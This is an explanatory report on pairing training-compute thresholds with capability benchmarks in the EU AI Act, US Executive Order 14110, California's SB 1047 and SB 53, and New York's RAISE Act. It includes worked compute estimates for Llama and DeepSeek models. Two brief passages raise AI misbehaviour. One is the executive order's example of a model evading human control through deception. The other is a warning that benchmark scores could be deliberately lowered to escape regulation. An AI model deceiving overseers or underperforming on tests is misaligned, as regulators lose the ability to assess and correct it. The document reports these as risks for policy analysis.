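# Choosing capability benchmarks to accompany compute thresholds in AI law

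## Training compute, benchmarks and legal thresholds

A compute threshold is the amount of calculation used in training above which a legal rule applies to an AI model. The European Union, California and New York all have one. Developers can easily count this calculation, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Since 2023, lawmakers and scientists have therefore tried to pair compute thresholds with benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. It is hard to choose tests that sort models better than compute does and still work for very different kinds of models.

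### Estimating training compute

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer feeds data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as additions and multiplications, performed during training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

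For a language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and pieces of words into which developers cut their text. The formula is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, explains the six in the formula 6ND. (The study shares its title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper.) When a token passes forward through the model, each of the model's N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. A backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, 4N. Each token therefore takes 6N operations, and training on D tokens takes 6ND.

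Two models that Meta released in July 2024 show the formula at work. Both belong to the Llama 3.1 family. One has 70 billion parameters and the other 405 billion, and Meta trained them on about 15 trillion and 15.6 trillion tokens:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- 405 billion parameters: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The larger figure agrees with the one Meta's Llama Team published in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The EU's threshold for its heaviest duties is 10^25, so only the larger model exceeds it. That model used about 120 times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts at 3.14 × 10^23.

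The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues included that computation for the 405-billion-parameter model and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers an error of 30%. Even if the smaller model's true figure were 30% higher than the estimate, it would be 8.2 × 10^24, which is still under the threshold.

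The mistake can be much larger for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through a few of many sub-networks and the rest do no arithmetic for that token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters in N. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, but using the total would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

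One can also estimate compute without looking inside the model, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached in practice. The Commission gives the example of an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a top speed of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% use, the total is about 10^23 operations. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree and at worst differ by a factor of two. That difference doesn't matter for most models, but it would be enough to put the 70-billion-parameter Llama model over 10^25.

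Which operations to count toward the total is still debatable. Post-training is the work that follows the first large training run, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because it usually added only about 1% to the compute of the models they knew, but the EU and California count it.

### Benchmarks, modalities and training goals

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Many consist of multiple-choice questions. A question might ask how far a stone falls from rest in three seconds, ignoring air resistance, and offer 15, 30, 44 or 88 metres. The model picks an option, a program compares it with the answer key (44 metres), and the score is the percentage of questions the model gets right. Random guessing among four options scores about 25%, so a score of 30% is barely better than chance.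 Other benchmarks ask for a short computer program and score it by running it.

The two Llama models also show how much the measured gap between models depends on the test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives scores of 46.7 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 51.1 for the 405-billion-parameter one, a difference of 4.4 points for models whose training compute differs by a factor of six. On HumanEval, a programming test, the gap is 8.5 points (80.5 against 89.0). On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it is only 1.7 points (95.1 against 96.8) because both models score close to the maximum, which is called saturation. A lawmaker who looked only at GSM8K would see two nearly equal models, although EU law puts them in different classes.

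No single benchmark fits every model, partly because models differ in modality, the kinds of input and output they handle, such as text, image, audio or video. Meta's description of Llama 3.1 lists multilingual text as its input, and multilingual text and code as its output. A speech recogniser takes in audio and produces text, while many image generators take in text and produce pictures. A written physics exam is useless for testing a model that only produces images. A model's modalities can also change after the first training run. The Llama Team built experimental versions that could handle images and speech by attaching separately trained components, without changing the language model's own parameters.

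The other reason is what developers train the model to do. In its first and longest stage of training, Llama learned to predict the next token in text of every sort, and a model that does this well picks up a broad range of abilities. Transcribing speech, forecasting weather and playing chess are much narrower goals, but a developer can use just as much compute on them. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech. That is ten times the amount at which the EU begins to treat a model that generates language as general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission does not count the transcription model as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well.

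### What a legal threshold does

A legal threshold is a measured value that triggers legal consequences. In the simplest design, a model that crosses the threshold becomes a covered model, and its developer must, for example, publish safety plans or report serious incidents.

The EU's upper compute threshold creates a rebuttable presumption, which is a conclusion that an authority draws from one fact until somebody disproves it. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 52* of the same text, the developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model is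 still classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on other criteria. In practice, the threshold determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

Any such line can go wrong in two ways. It can cover a model that has none of the abilities the law is worried about, which costs the developer money and the regulator attention. Or it can miss a model that does have them. Setting compute against capability gives four cases:

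| | Capability below the law's concern | Capability at the level of the law's concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute above the threshold** | Error: harmless model covered | Correct: capable model covered |
| **Compute below the threshold** | Correct: harmless model left out | Error: capable model missed |

Lawmakers know about both errors. The Commission concedes that a model may exceed its lower threshold without being general, or be general without reaching it. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be needed.

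Moving the compute threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A higher threshold exempts some harmless models but also lets more capable ones escape regulation, while a lower threshold does the reverse. Keeping the threshold unchanged doesn't solve the problem either, because developers keep training larger models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. To reduce both errors together, a regulator needs more information about each model than its compute, which is the reason to add benchmarks.

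The table simplifies by equating capability with danger, whereas Heim and Koessler describe a longer chain. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these links is firm. Risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. A benchmark shortens the chain by measuring capability directly, but the link from capability to harm remains as uncertain as before.

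### Compute and benchmark scores compared

A great advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can tell before training whether they are likely to cross one. Large training runs need so much hardware that developers plan them in detail, according to *Recital 112* of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be fairly sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins. A regulator could then ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts most small firms. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they called optimistic, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

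Training compute is easy to calculate, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of verifying them. As a partial remedy, Erben and colleagues propose using benchmarks to check these figures, with an investigation if a model performs unusually well for its reported compute.

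A benchmark score is a closer measure of what the law is meant to regulate than training compute is, but it arrives later and takes more work. The model must be far enough along to test, and someone must decide how to test it. Elicitation, the choice of prompts, tools and computing budget that draws out a model's best performance, affects the score. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 83.6 with five worked examples in the prompt and 86.0 with no examples but step-by-step reasoning. A capability threshold, which is a level of measured ability above which a legal rule applies, could fall between those two numbers, in which case the law would have to specify the prompt as well as the score.

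Developers can also influence scores deliberately. When the Llama Team added practice problems from GSM8K late in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, its score on that benchmark rose by 24%, while the same change had almost no effect on the largest model. Developers usually want higher scores to compete in the market, but a capability threshold may give them a reason to want lower ones. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer might reduce its score on a particular benchmark to escape regulation while leaving the model's real abilities largely intact. Compute is harder to manipulate this way because, with a given training method, using less of it produces a weaker model.

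Some definitions start from benchmarks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of tests. This definition adjusts automatically as AI improves, but a developer cannot tell whether it is covered without knowing how other developers' models score. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that regulators more often use thresholds of compute, revenue or spending.

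Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, then capability tests to decide which safety measures a model needs. This order makes sense on grounds of cost, but it addresses only one of the two possible errors. Testing only models above the compute threshold can spare a harmless model unnecessary safety measures, but it cannot find a capable model below the threshold. Finding one would require some benchmarking of models below the threshold.

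Three training compute thresholds recur in AI law. The EU uses two, 10^23 and 10^25. The highest, 10^26, appeared in a 2023 US executive order and again in California's SB 53 (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York then adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the New York law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

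| Training compute above | Law or guidance | Category of model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines on the AI Act (2025) | General-purpose AI model, if it also generates certain modalities |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk, by presumption |
| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Model with reporting duties |
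| 10^26 operations | California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model |
| 10^26 operations | New York RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | Frontier model |

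## 2023 to 2024: compute thresholds and benchmark clauses in the first laws

The 10^26 threshold dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order combined a description of dangerous capabilities with a compute threshold. In 2024, the EU's AI Act and California's bill SB 1047 also combined capability with compute, but each gave the two a different legal role.

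### Executive Order 14110

Section 3(k) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" largely by what they could do. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data and was useful in many contexts. It also performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards that made it refuse dangerous requests.

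A company cannot check a definition like this on the day a training run begins. Section 4.2(b) therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and gave interim thresholds. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. The reports covered current and planned training, protection of the model's parameters against theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

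The two limits were far apart in practice. The order also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size running at half its top speed would need about 23 days to reach 10^26 operations and 33 minutes to reach 10^23. At the prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the smaller run would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

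The order did not explain how it derived either number. A lower threshold for biology makes sense if a model trained only on biological sequences can become dangerous with far less compute than a general model, a question that came up again in 2025 because of larger biological models. The lower threshold also covered models outside the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model. For example, training a protein model with 9 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND formula. Its developer had to report it, although the model was too small and its data too narrow to meet the definition.

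Section 4.1 of the order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 270 days to launch an initiative on benchmarks for AI capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Secretary of Commerce could have used those benchmarks when updating the reporting conditions, but the order did not require it.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a first filter, but argue that such a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, with heavier ones reserved for models that a better measure has identified. They think compute can justify notifying a regulator, testing the model and perhaps a few precautions, which the developer could drop if the tests showed they were unnecessary. The executive order largely fits this approach, since it required developers to report on models above its compute threshold but did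 not ban their release.

Other fields of law use similar filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. The number of users helps the regulator decide which platforms to examine, though it doesn't prove that a platform does harm. Compute has the further advantage that outsiders can verify it. A cloud company can count the operations a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model, whereas a capability test requires access to the model.

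Heim and Koessler were partly answering a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who doubted that compute tracks risk and expected compute thresholds to become obsolete quickly. They agreed that compute is a very crude proxy, but expected its usefulness to decline gradually, if at all. That is less certain given estimates they cite that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while usually adding very little to the operation count. On those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler would rely on capability tests to catch that gain, but models below the compute threshold would not be tested.

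Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add a third kind of threshold, based on risk, and give each kind its own function:

- A compute threshold is easy to apply early and serves as the first filter.
- A capability threshold is a better guide to danger, and can decide whether a developer must add safety measures before going ahead.
- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. It might specify how far a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

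Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for that kind of precision, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the capability threshold, which guides the company's decisions.

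The benchmark provisions that EU and Californian lawmakers wrote in 2024 test general ability by comparing a model with the best models of its time or of a given year. They differ from capability thresholds derived from risk limits, which concern a particular dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. A high general score is better evidence of capability than a large compute figure, but it doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. A general benchmark is therefore more like a second filter than a trigger for specific safety measures.

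### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties for models apply only to general-purpose ones. Article 3(63) requires such a model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The privacy association IAPP notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

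Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act gives two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under point (b), the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The legal test is capability, and exceeding the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51(2) only creates a presumption that a model satisfies point (a).

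Article 3(64) makes that test relative to the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. The compute presumption can therefore diverge from the test. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, will remain subject to the presumption as long as the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, even as its abilities fall further behind those of the best models every year.

In the opposite case, a model trained with, say, 5 × 10^24 FLOP matches the best models. It raises no presumption, but it satisfies point (a) directly. Under Article 52, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition in point (a), or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Read literally, this duty covers the provider of the smaller model. Yet the Act names no benchmark, sets no score and doesn't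 settle which models count as the most advanced, so the provider would struggle to tell whether the duty applied. The compute threshold is the only figure in Article 51, and in practice classification depends mostly on it. *AI Act* (2025), from European Parliament Research, summarises the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", which is correct about the legal test but describes everyday practice less well.

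Article 51(3) gives the Commission a way to narrow this gap. The Commission can amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators, for reasons that include more efficient algorithms and hardware. It does so through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The European Commission (2025) lists the systemic-risk threshold among the parts of the Act that it can change. Oddly, Article 51(3) refers to "thresholds" in both of the preceding paragraphs, although the first contains no number. This can sensibly be read as allowing the Commission to put a benchmark score there. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading because it describes compute as one approximation of capability, to be supplemented with benchmarks.

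A provider that wants to rebut the presumption must base its case on the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This is because Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. A company whose large training run produced a mediocre model could offer benchmark results as evidence. The Commission would then have to consider whether the company had tried hard enough to get good results.

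For a model that the Commission designates under point (b), Annex XIII lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the model's input and output modalities
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and the tools it can use
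- its reach in the EU market, presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion concerns measured capability in general, and it names no particular test. The first three are inputs to training, and the last two concern how widely people use the model. The annex does not weight the criteria. Because point (b) covers equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities, the Commission could designate a very popular model with middling benchmark scores. A provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and at least six months after designation.

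### The benchmark clause in California's SB 1047

California came closer to writing benchmarks into the definition of a covered model. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. As introduced, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that one could reasonably expect to show "similar performance on benchmarks commonly used" for leading foundation models. It also covered models that fell below the threshold on one benchmark but had similar general capability, which would have made it harder to escape the law by doing badly on a single test.

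In the bill as introduced, the words "in 2024" followed the 10^26 figure, so the threshold could be read as applying only to training carried out that year. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) noted that the words were left over from earlier drafting and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The 16 April version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used them again, but more clearly, in its second criterion. That criterion now covered a model trained with enough compute to be expected to show "similar or greater performance" than a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

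This made the performance of 2024 a fixed standard. The EU's definition moves with the best models, but California's would have stayed the same, so the law would have covered smaller and smaller training runs as developers learned to reach that performance with less compute. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, had welcomed the idea in February in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*.

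Benchmark results could also exempt a model from the bill's main duties. The April version let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as enabling mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing $500 million in damage. One way to qualify was to show that the model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model already known to lack such capabilities, and would have no greater general capability. The bill thus selected models by compute and general benchmarks, then used dangerous capabilities to decide which of them needed the full precautions.

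The clause named no benchmarks. The Astral Codex Ten post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* called the objection to this vagueness reasonable but defended the clause. It argued that any single benchmark is too easy to fake, that companies already compare their models on a common series of tests, and that officials and judges could settle the doubtful cases. That is a good answer for models far above or below the line, but closer to it, the result could depend on the choice of test.

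The two Llama models give a rough idea of the problem. Suppose that a score rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute. Extending the line through the two models to 10^26 operations gives these reference scores:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B (6.3 × 10^24) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | Extrapolated to 10^26 | Shortfall of the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 46.7 | 51.1 | 53.5 | 6.8 points |
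| HumanEval | 80.5 | 89.0 | 93.6 | 13.1 points |
| GSM8K | 95.1 | 96.8 | 97.7 | 2.6 points |

The smaller model used about a sixteenth of the threshold amount. Its arithmetic score is arguably similar to that of the imaginary reference model, but its programming score is not, and the bill set no margin for what counted as "similar". Two models are also far too few to establish a straight line, especially near the maximum score. Lawyers would have had to rely on this kind of extrapolation because, in spring 2024, there was no known model of the reference size to test. In its June analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put the most advanced existing models at roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations. Even if a model of the reference size had existed, a court would have had to choose which developer's model to use, since two developers can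 get different results from the same compute.

The exemption also had a statistical problem. Suppose a weaker model has a 5% chance of beating a stronger one on any given benchmark, through luck or strength in a particular area. If the results are independent, the weaker model has a 60% chance of scoring lower on all of ten benchmarks, but only a 36% chance on all of twenty. Adding benchmarks would make the comparison more informative, but it would also make a harmless model more likely to lose this route to the exemption.

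The first version of the bill left the choice of benchmarks to "industry best practices" and standard-setting organisations. Industry practice at the time was largely whatever developers chose to publish. The April version dropped the reference to best practices and kept a standard of reasonable expectation, which the developer would apply first and the Attorney General or a court could later dispute. Operators of large computing clusters had a harder task, because whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, they had to assess whether the customer intended to deploy such a model on the cluster. An operator can count operations, but under the performance clause, how much compute was "enough" depended on the efficiency of the customer's training methods, which an operator cannot normally see.

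Timing was the most serious difficulty. Before training began, a developer without an exemption had to have security measures, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. It would know its planned compute by then, and could use scaling laws, which relate compute to prediction error, to forecast how well the model would predict text. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast. Heim and Koessler point out that abilities sometimes appear to jump as the error falls gradually, and they exclude capability tests from the first filter because the results come too late. The model would also not yet have gone through post-training, which could improve it as much as using 5 to 20 times the compute.

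A cautious developer planning a training run well below 10^26 operations would therefore have had to assume that the law might cover its model. The bill excused a good-faith mistake about the exemption if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied. That provision didn't mention mistakes about whether the model was covered. The EU avoids much of this problem by using compute to trigger the early notification, after which the provider and the Commission can argue about capability. California could have done something similar by using compute to determine which precautions apply during training, and named benchmarks to determine after training whether a smaller model should also be covered.

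### From benchmarks to training cost

The state Senate passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, with the benchmark clause intact. The opposition came mainly from industry. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the words "similar or greater performance" would eventually cover smaller models, even ones that did worse on any given benchmark. Wiener announced a narrower definition at a public meeting. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to the news site Transformer's *Wiener*.

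The amendments of 5 June removed the benchmark clause. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. Wiener replaced the clause with a dollar threshold to reassure smaller developers, who could easily see from it that the law would never apply to them. Nobody had tested the clause on real models and found that it classified them badly.

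The new test would loosen the law over time instead of tightening it. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition was already the harder of the two to meet. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, the effective threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26 after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2 years, even before the bill's adjustment for inflation. Each year, a model just below the threshold would be trained with more compute and probably better algorithms.

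Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected to this. He argued that the earlier bill had grown stronger over time and that the new one would grow weaker. He saw the benchmark-based exemption as adequate protection for harmless models and blamed industry lobbying for the change. He also thought the practical effect might be small, because companies at the frontier would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, and a developer some way behind them could have claimed the exemption anyway. His argument that the effect might be small depends on the frontier models being the dangerous ones, and it is weaker if a cheaper model can reach a dangerous level of ability.

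The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed a different way to keep the definition current. From 2027, a new state body called the Frontier Model Division would be able to change the compute threshold. The committee reasoned that the threshold might need to fall if models trained with 10^25 operations one day became capable of serious harm, or rise if models trained with 10^26 turned out to be harmless and overwhelmed the regulator with pointless work. However, the Division could not change the $100 million condition, so lowering the compute threshold would not bring in any model that cost less than that. The committee also removed the limited duty exemption, the last provision that used general benchmarks to decide which duties applied.

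| Version of SB 1047 | Main test for a newly trained model |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance on common benchmarks |
| 16 April 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to be expected to match a 10^26 model of 2024 on general benchmarks |
| 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million |
| 20 June 2024 | The same, but with a compute number that the regulator could change from 2027 |

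The Legislature passed the bill at the end of August with the compute and cost conditions intact, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for concentrating on the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous or more so. Senator Wiener complained in a reply published by his office that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

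Newsom's objection applied especially to the cost condition that Wiener had added to calm the bill's opponents. Restoring the April clause would have answered only part of the objection. The clause could reach a smaller model with strong general performance, but it could miss a specialised model for designing proteins, which might do poorly on every common benchmark and still be dangerous. In its 2025 bill, SB 53, the California Legislature kept the 10^26 threshold but included neither a benchmark clause nor a minimum training cost.

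## 2024 to 2025: why equal compute stopped meaning equal capability

A compute threshold works best if a given number of operations produces roughly the same ability in every model. By the time California settled on 10^26 operations in SB 53, developers had several ways to get more ability from the same number of operations: better algorithms and data, distillation, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and more computation while the model answers. These methods raise scores on some benchmarks much more than on others.

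### Better algorithms and data

Some of the compute in a training run barely improves the model. If a dataset contains the same web page fifty times, training on most of the copies adds almost nothing. Developers who remove duplicates and poor text, or who improve the model's design, get a more capable model from the same compute.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on a later model, states that V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet V3 scored 59.1 on GPQA Diamond, a hard selection of the GPQA science questions, while Meta reported 51.1 on GPQA for Llama. The companies may have used different questions and prompts, so the size of the lead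 is uncertain, but based on compute alone, Llama should have scored much higher than V3. The EU's presumption applies to Llama but not to V3.

Better design may not explain all of this. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives many examples of small models beating large ones, but the examples compare parameters, and compute also depends on the number of training tokens. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best score for a model of up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much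 as training a 176-billion-parameter model on about 680 billion tokens, so a small model can beat a large one without having used less compute. The comparison between V3 and Llama is better evidence because it is in FLOP.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The student may learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or to imitate the teacher's written answers. Either way, it learns from solutions that the teacher could produce only after a much larger training run.

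DeepSeek tried this with R1, the reasoning model it built from V3. It assembled about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems with answers it had checked, and trained six smaller open models to imitate them. The results below include AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. The middle column gives the score for the model's most common answer across 64 attempts at each question.

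| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 9.3 | 13.4 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 16.0 | 26.7 | 65.0 |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 |
| R1 student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 49.1 |
| R1 student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 86.7 | 65.2 |

The smallest student model scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics (AIME) but 16 points lower in science (GPQA). If a regulator used only one of these benchmarks, its choice would determine which model ranked higher. Student models learn mainly what their teacher model demonstrates, so a set of benchmarks has to include subjects that the demonstrations did not cover.

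The extra training took little compute. DeepSeek went through the examples two or three times and limited each to 32,768 tokens. Even if every example had reached that limit, three passes for the 32-billion-parameter student would have taken only 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a six-hundredth of the EU's upper threshold. When DeepSeek trained the student's base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation, the model scored only 47.0 on AIME.

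*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) used far fewer examples, training the same base model on R1's answers to all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. As the title indicates, even this small set can improve the model more than reinforcement learning does.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and the training program makes successful attempts more likely in future. DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked the results. Leaving aside a smaller matter of format, a correct answer earned a reward r of 1 and a wrong one 0. The program then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

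A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to write text like the correct answers and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

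R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 problems each. Without being shown how, the model also began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

The finished R1 and the ordinary V3 share the same base model, so their scores show which benchmarks register the difference:

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
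| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 88.5 | 90.8 |

A legal test based on MMLU would barely distinguish the two models. V3 already scored close to the maximum, and the questions depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning.

DeepSeek reports that turning the base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. If each chip ran at 40% of a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, that is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6% of V3's first training run. Erben and colleagues and the research group Epoch AI put the share at about 20%. These estimates give R1 a total of between about 3.5 and 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. R1 scored 79.8 on AIME, level with OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of the time, which scored 79.2. There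 was therefore a good case that R1 met the capability test in Article 51 of the AI Act without triggering the compute presumption.

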